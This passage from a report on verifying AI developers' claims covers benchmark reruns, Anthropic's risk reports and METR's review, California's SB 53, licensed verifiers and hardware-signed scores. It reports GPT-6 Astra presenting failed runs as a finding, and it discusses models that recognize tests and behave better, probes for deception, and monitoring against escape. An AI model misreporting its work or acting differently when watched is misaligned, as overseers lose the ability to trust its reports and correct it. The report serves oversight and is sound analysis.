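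Reruns often support the developer. In spring 2025 Epoch tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA-Diamond and got about 84%, the same score Google had reported. With 198 questions, the standard error is 2.6 points, so even 80% would not have contradicted Google. ARC Prize's tests confirmed OpenAI's point about settings, and Epoch's test of o3 agreed with OpenAI's lower figure. Agreements attract less attention than disputes, so press coverage probably makes developers' scores look less reliable than they are.

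A successful rerun confirms only that the model gets that score on that test. If the answers have leaked or the questions are faulty, an outside tester will reproduce the error. Epoch has therefore begun to audit benchmarks. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Epoch had rated one of the eight benchmarks in its latest round as verified and three as flawed. Epoch could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) is about the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

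Some launch claims are also hard to reproduce exactly. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations, so an outside tester could confirm both scores and still measure different times.

### Who pays for the checks

Testing has become expensive. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, so few universities or customers could repeat them for every new model. Many organizations that can afford to test depend on the AI industry for money or access.

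Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks and has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, investor research by Sacra. Sacra argues that this business gives Arena a strong reason to stay neutral, because developers would not pay for a ranking that nobody trusted. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but the incentive best deters favoritism that outsiders can see, and few outsiders knew about the private testing of variants until Singh and colleagues published their study.

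In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers. The rules cover current employment by an AI company but not recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. They also let a tester's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that no such rule can deal with the fear of losing access, since a tester that publishes a harsh result may not get the next model before launch.

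Bak-Coleman illustrates the loopholes with an invented family of investors and evaluators, and does not identify a test result that a conflict of interest changed. Still, auditors and medical journals restrict or disclose ties of this kind, and the FrontierMath dispute showed that even a careful tester can keep an important one private.

Independent funding would not solve every problem. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

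### Terms of service and changing models

A tester who can pay for access may still need the developer's permission. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) reported that six of nine model providers restricted benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere's terms did so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The count of six therefore reflects legal uncertainty more than outright bans.

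Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in the summer of 2025 under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. Anthropic said at the time that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Epoch and other testers continue to publish results for all the leading models, so the clauses have not stopped independent testing. But they may discourage small research groups that cannot afford a legal dispute, and the company whose product is being tested decides whether to enforce them.

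Abraham and Bucknall also found that customers cannot confirm that the model they use is the one the developer tested. Seven of the nine companies published quantitative safety results, but none offered a way to match those results to the model that answers a customer's request. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its reports, although some of its figures were the highest from several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 used general names that did not correspond to the dated versions customers could select. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months.

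The Llama 4 problem can therefore also arise after launch. A developer may test and release the same model, then change its instructions, its safety filters or the model itself under the same name. An outside tester who reran the benchmark could detect a large change but could not tell what caused it. The hosting company Replicate offers a partial remedy by giving each version an identifier calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that nothing has changed since the test. Developers could extend the idea to models whose contents are secret by signing their results.

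One person scored the companies' documents, and a co-author then checked the evidence, so other readers might judge some clauses differently. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

### Equal scores and unequal work

A benchmark score can be free of leaks, lucky selection and shortcuts and still predict little about a customer's own work. Epoch's studies of its staff's tasks offer some of the most direct evidence on how well scores predict such work, because Epoch also maintains an index that combines many benchmarks into one number.

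In November 2026, Hong compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2. The two scored about the same on Epoch's index, but on tasks from Epoch's own staff, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A manager at Epoch who relied on the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful.

In the October round, the two companies' previous models scored close to each other on the index and tied at 65% on the staff tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's new model did no better on the staff tasks than its predecessor, while Anthropic's improved by 17 points.

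In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran might have given it credit. The November study also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using them as graders.

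The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks because the October round had only 11 tasks. A 60-point difference on one task would change the average gap by more than 5 points. Epoch's staff also wrote the standard and graded the work, and they may need different things from a research assistant than a law firm or a factory does.

Part of the mismatch comes from combining different skills into a single number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the index down by field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A software company that chose by overall score would have picked the weaker model for software engineering. The overall scores can also change. By October 23, Epoch listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 166.

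Other tests of realistic work produce different rankings. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. This does not contradict Epoch's result, because the two groups tested different kinds of work.

The Remote Labor Index applies a harsher standard: whether a paying client would accept an AI system's work on a real freelance project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index was first published. The newer models also had better scaffolding, so the models themselves may account for only part of the increase. Because people judge every project against a professional's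 work, the result is easier for a buyer to interpret than most benchmark scores. But a buyer who mainly does legal research would learn little from an average that includes animation, architecture and audio production.

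## Frontier AI safety claims and the laws against misleading statements

When a developer publishes a benchmark score to show that its model can do something, outsiders can often rerun the test. Passing every test gives only weak support to the claim that a model is safe, meaning that it will not sabotage the company's research, escape the company's control or help anyone build a biological weapon. As with the AI-written acne prescriptions, a record without failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, about 3/n after n independent tests. A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show that failures occur less than once in a million tasks.

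Even three million runs would prove little if the model behaved better in tests than in real use. Developers therefore combine tests with internal records, monitoring and staff judgement, most of which the public cannot see. Since January 2026, a developer that misleads the public about these risks can be fined in California.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The second, its August *Risk Report* (2026), covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research,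 in which AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, at "low", but was less sure of that rating than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

The misalignment rating rests on eight claims, several of them about probabilities. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all of its behavior and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these arguments and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, so its conclusion is stronger than any single argument supports. Combining the arguments this way is legitimate if they fail independently. But if a model could hide its aims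 from every test, earlier models might have done so too, which would weaken several of the arguments at once. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

The August report also corrected an earlier safety claim. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filters meant to catch dangerous biology requests did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict because of this gap. Outsiders could not have found the error by testing the public model, because it concerned the company's internal operations. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it.

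### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. It also wrote an updated version to account for expected changes to Anthropic's public report.

METR's later reviews of the August report differed widely in how much access the reviewers had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but they cannot discover that the company has left out or misread its own data.

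METR had much more time and access for the section on automated research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data.

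Anthropic gave METR training metrics, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore check how Anthropic had interpreted its benchmark scores but could not rerun the benchmarks on those models.

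### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The version METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

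The number matters because Anthropic had made it a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the policy that took effect in July. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than other inputs such as more computing power. A reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, even though the private report showed that it might already have crossed it.

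METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because a difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic's wording matched its central estimate but did not disclose how little confidence Anthropic had that the acceleration was below two.

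METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, separately estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

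METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Staff impressions were of little help. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run. Microsoft's survey evidence for Copilot had the same weakness.

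METR's October estimate doesn't prove that the August report was wrong about July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said in its amended share filing that it had met the threshold, and it can be separately liable to investors for that statement.

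### The redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the removed details were confidential and could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

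Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot tell whether another careful analyst would have reached the same figure.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR but could not provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues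 to assess.

The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for the report to be shared in confidence by December 11. His argument is strong, because the risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a committee could read it privately. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, and the committee would need technical advisers to judge what it read. But METR handled the same evidence for eleven weeks under agreed terms, so confidential review is evidently possible.

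Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could also request an outside review of a risk report but had not requested one of the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What California forbids

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

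The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a model rarely makes mistakes in medical advice would therefore fall outside the ban, though the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue it.

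An exception protects any statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Anthropic stated its February conclusion about biological risk in good faith if it did not know that its filters were off, but a court could still ask whether a reasonable developer would have failed to notice for eleven months.

A case over the August sentence about the factor of 2 would be hard to bring. A prosecutor would first have to show that a statement about the speed of research concerns catastrophic risk or its management, which is arguable because Anthropic treats that speed as a warning sign. Anthropic could answer that its best estimate was below 2 and that it thought this estimate too high. The FTC's test of overall impression would help the prosecutor, since readers probably took "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was confident, but SB 53 does not spell out that test.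 METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer who relied on a false safety claim must sue under another law. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

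SB 53 also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the framework's wording matters. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and none scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly break its framework by not pausing, so the penalty gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company would score 54% if it matched its best peer on each criterion, which suggests that firmer commitments are feasible.

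### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It sets higher fines for repeated violations and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The European Union's AI Act protects the regulator from being misled, whereas California's ban protects the public. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to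 evaluate it. It can also fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their models for systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

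| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Misleading statements | Ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk | Broadly similar ban | Fines for misleading the Commission |
| Outside evaluation | Large developers must disclose how far they used it | Broadly similar | The code expects it, with exceptions |
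| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

None of these laws would clearly have forced Anthropic to publish what it removed from METR's report. METR's assessment is not one of the documents that SB 53 requires a developer to publish. Even in those documents, a developer can redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies each redaction as far as it can and keeps the original for five years. The European Commission could ask Anthropic for the underlying evidence, but it would have to keep trade secrets confidential.

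### Complaints and the federal challenge

The best-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group argued that the framework therefore required additional safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute is an example of the problem with vague frameworks that Stelling and colleagues identified. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty against any developer under SB 53, and the European Commission does not appear to have fined one under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

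The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have overridden any. SB 53 therefore remains in force, though a court could strike down all or part of it. Its ban on misleading statements by companies is probably among the easier parts to defend, because states have long had similar laws for advertising.

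### When a model suspects a test

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in a share d of the tests it does not recognize, and always behaves well in the share q that it does. Its chance of passing all n tests is

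(1 − (1 − q) × d)ⁿ

With 500 tests and a d of 1%, a dangerous model that recognizes none of the tests has less than a 1% chance of passing them all. If it recognizes 96% of them, its chance of passing them all is about 82%. A reviewer who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous could lower that estimate to below 0.1% in the first case, but only to about 8% in the second.

The institute's figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure that it is, and even a model that is sure may behave no differently. A model might also suspect a test during real work, which would make a good test record more informative. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know how often this happens.

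In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu make the general argument that tests of behavior cannot prove a model has no dangerous aim, because a model that hides one during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. METR's estimate is also fragile by the first criterion, whether or not it is correct.

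Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access outside testers routinely have. They judged that testers cannot now obtain, at scale, the evidence that SB 53's claims require. They accept that behavioral tests work well for claims about bias or whether a model has a certain ability. For hidden aims, they recommend giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings.

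Seth and Sankarapu discuss linear probes, which use patterns in a model's internal activity to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. In one experiment, probes flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. But at those rates, if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged answers will be honest. Researchers also need known examples of deception to build a probe, and deception in a new model may produce a different internal pattern. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter alone.

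Their account of the law is less convincing. They write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in an earlier, vetoed bill, but it kept penalties of up to $1 million, as Stelling and colleagues note. The law also requires a developer only to avoid misleading people about the risk of hidden aims, not to prove that its model has none. An investigator can often check for misleading statements by comparing what the company says publicly with its internal records, as METR did. Those records can confirm a statement such as "our tests found no sign of hidden aims, but the model often suspected a test", but not the broader claim that "the model has no hidden aims".

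Developers can also reply that they do not depend on the model's honesty in tests. Anthropic's August report describes safeguards such as monitoring the model's work inside the company, confining it to restricted computing environments and reviewing its code changes. If these would stop a badly behaved model from causing serious harm, failing to detect a model's aim matters less. Anthropic can test the safeguards by planting bad behavior and counting how much of it they catch, though a very capable model might find a weakness that the planted examples did not expose.

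Experimenters can also intervene directly on a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with artificial tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's misbehavior increased somewhat. The result supports Seth and Sankarapu's concern that ordinary tests can make a model look better behaved than it is. It also supports their proposed remedy, because researchers with access to the model's internals could measure part of the effect.

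### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, bases its main safety claim on what happened on the road. The company compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the record of human drivers in similar conditions. It found 82% fewer injury crashes, as Fortune reported in November 2026. The calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

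This figure comes from ordinary journeys, so a car cannot improve it by recognizing a test. The sample is also large. In earlier analyses, Waymo estimated that human drivers have roughly four injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,080 over the same distance. An 82% reduction would leave about 190, and chance alone would vary the estimated reduction only between about 79% and 85%.

Outsiders can check much of this. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving to the federal road safety agency, which publishes the reports, and Waymo releases its own crash data and mileage. Outsiders rely more on Waymo for the number of miles, although California's regulators also collect mileage from the company. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to analyze insurance claims and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over about 25 million earlier miles. That analysis used a different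 source of data, but it was not fully independent because Waymo took part.

The human rate is the easiest part to dispute. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo's published method adjusts the human figure upward. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, removing that adjustment would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 73%. Critics can do this calculation themselves and see that the conclusion still holds, but readers of METR's redacted assessment can't do a similar check.

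Even so, the record covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, a problem that could easily be missed in an average based mostly on city streets. The record is also less informative about deaths, because at the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison.

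Catastrophes are far rarer, so an AI developer cannot count them to show that it has prevented them. It could count smaller events, such as attempts by its models to leave a restricted computing environment, per million real internal tasks. If it published the number of tasks, its definition of an attempt and any change in its monitoring, outsiders could compare the rate from one model to the next. They would still need someone with access to the company's logs to confirm that it had counted every attempt.

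## Proposals for licensed verifiers of AI claims

METR needed no license to review Anthropic's evidence, and it worked on terms that Anthropic had accepted. Several proposals would make this kind of review a regulated profession. They center on the independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets stated criteria.

In November, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed design for verifiers in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. All four work in AI evaluation and might benefit from a larger market for it, but their design would place stricter requirements on verifiers than the laws passed so far.

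### How a verification would proceed

Lawmakers would first decide which uses of AI need an outside check. They would consider how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how much the system does on its own, and whether people can contest its decisions. The use matters more than the model, so an employer would not need a verifier for a model that drafts emails but might need one if the same model screens job applicants. Even then, an existing regulator or the developer's own tests could be enough. Verifiers would not choose which risks matter, because they could use that power to impose their own views or create demand for their services.

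Before testing, the verifier would file a plan that states the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed. Medical researchers similarly register trials in advance, because a published plan makes it harder to leave out an unwelcome result.

In the hiring example, the verifier would then need information from both the developer, which has the training data and test records, and the employer, which has the complaints and knows how often recruiters overrule the system. Kalkar and colleagues quote a Virginia study's warning that a verifier who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access. The verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not earn a pass by withholding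 records. Such access problems have occurred in Michigan, where the unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system and failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely records.

A finding would apply only within an "evaluation boundary", meaning one version of a system used for a stated purpose by certain people in a certain setting. Approval of a screening tool at a bank would not cover the same tool at a hospital, and the developer could not describe the underlying model as verified. The public would get a short statement of the boundary, the result and its limitations, while the company and the oversight body would get the full report. Buyers might take a "verified" badge to mean more than it does, so the rules on implied claims would still matter.

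When the developer updated the model, the verifier would have to review the finding and reassess the system. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so many findings would expire quickly.

### From Fathom's proposal to state law

Fathom, an AI policy group, is the main promoter of the idea. In its own 2025 survey, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of independent verification organizations (IVOs), although many respondents had probably not heard of them. Fathom also sponsored California's SB 813, the first state law to set up a general licensing framework for IVOs (Fathom, 2026).

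When the state Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, the bill's title still referred to a new AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. The final version gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney. In November, Newsom released a roadmap for carrying out the new AI laws, which Fathom said reflected many of its recommendations.

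| Law or bill | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Licenses verifiers by 2028; no company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
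| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Orders a study of the idea |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary license |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have federally licensed verifiers audit frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Would require very large developers to undergo a check every six months |

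Of the state laws, only Illinois's requires developers to accept an audit, and only for catastrophic risks. Verification under California's SB 813 is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline it. A voluntary scheme could still work if hospitals, banks or insurers refused to deal with unverified products, but SB 813 doesn't require them to.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper describes its own cost estimates as highly uncertain.

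| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
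| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new ways of evading detection |

At level 1, the auditor tests several versions of a model through its ordinary interface and relies largely on the company's statements for the rest. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's evaluations, interviews staff from several departments and checks that the audited model is the one in use. An auditor at this level could have caught a mismatch like the one between Meta's two versions of Llama 4. It might also have found that Anthropic's biology filters were off for contractors, but only if it had sampled that part of the company.

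When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January, existing practice had reached level 1 at best. They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Levels 1 and 2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, the possibility that worries skeptics most.

A developer that releases six models a year would pay roughly $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year for a level 1 audit of each. That is little for a leading company but could be prohibitive for a small one. A level 2 audit takes months, so the model's successor might come out before it ends. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with automatic monitoring of the model. A finding would lapse as soon as one of its stated assumptions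 stopped being true.

### How seldom governments ask for an outside check

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including the European Union, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. Ninety of these, about two thirds, provide for self-assessment, and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice between the two and are counted in both groups.

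Few of the provisions have much force. Only six are in binding law, and most of the rest are in guidance, strategies or unpassed bills. Only two of the six, one in the European Union and one in South Korea, impose a duty on the company that built the model. Many governments have set up institutes to test AI, but the European AI Office is the only evaluation body in the sample that can act on what it finds.

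These figures count rules rather than actual checks, give a strategy paper the same weight as a statute, and exclude the United States. They still suggest that Illinois's mandatory audits will be unusual internationally.

Schwab and colleagues also found that most provisions name a kind of test without stating what counts as passing. For those provisions, a verifier would have to invent a standard or accept the developer's.

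### Dubai's certificates

The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial laws, has the most explicit system of third-party certification in the survey. Its Regulation 10 covers AI systems that process personal data. It came into force in September 2023, and the authorities have enforced it since January 2026, according to Noqta (2026).

A company that uses such a system commercially for high-risk processing must appoint an officer responsible for it and have the system certified. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* explains that the district's data protection commissioner sets the certification scheme and approves the bodies that issue certificates. According to Vanta, which sells compliance software, each certificate covers one system rather than the whole company, a limit similar to the narrow boundary that Kalkar and colleagues want.

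Data protection law already included powers to accredit certifiers, so the commissioner did not need a new AI regulator. Using those powers made the scheme quicker to build but also shaped what it checks. A lender's system could presumably meet the rules on fairness, transparency and security while predicting defaults poorly.

Also, the scheme applies in only one district of the United Arab Emirates. In June and July 2026 the district consulted on amendments that would clarify when companies need certification and let the commissioner recognize outside certification schemes, according to Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* (2026). The amendments had not taken effect by August.

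### Scores signed by hardware

Readers of a verifier's report still have to trust the verifier. Technical attestation would replace part of that trust with a cryptographic check. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it.

The tester loads the questions and the grading program into the sealed area, and the developer loads the model. The hardware calculates a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file at all. After the test, it signs a record with a secret key tied to the chip:

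signed record = signature of (model hash, test hash, grading program hash, score)

Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key. If the developer also publishes the hash of the model it sells, outsiders can confirm that this model got this score on this test. People who downloaded Llama 4 could have seen at once that its hash differed from that of the version on the leaderboard. The test can also be run without the developer seeing the questions or the tester seeing the model.

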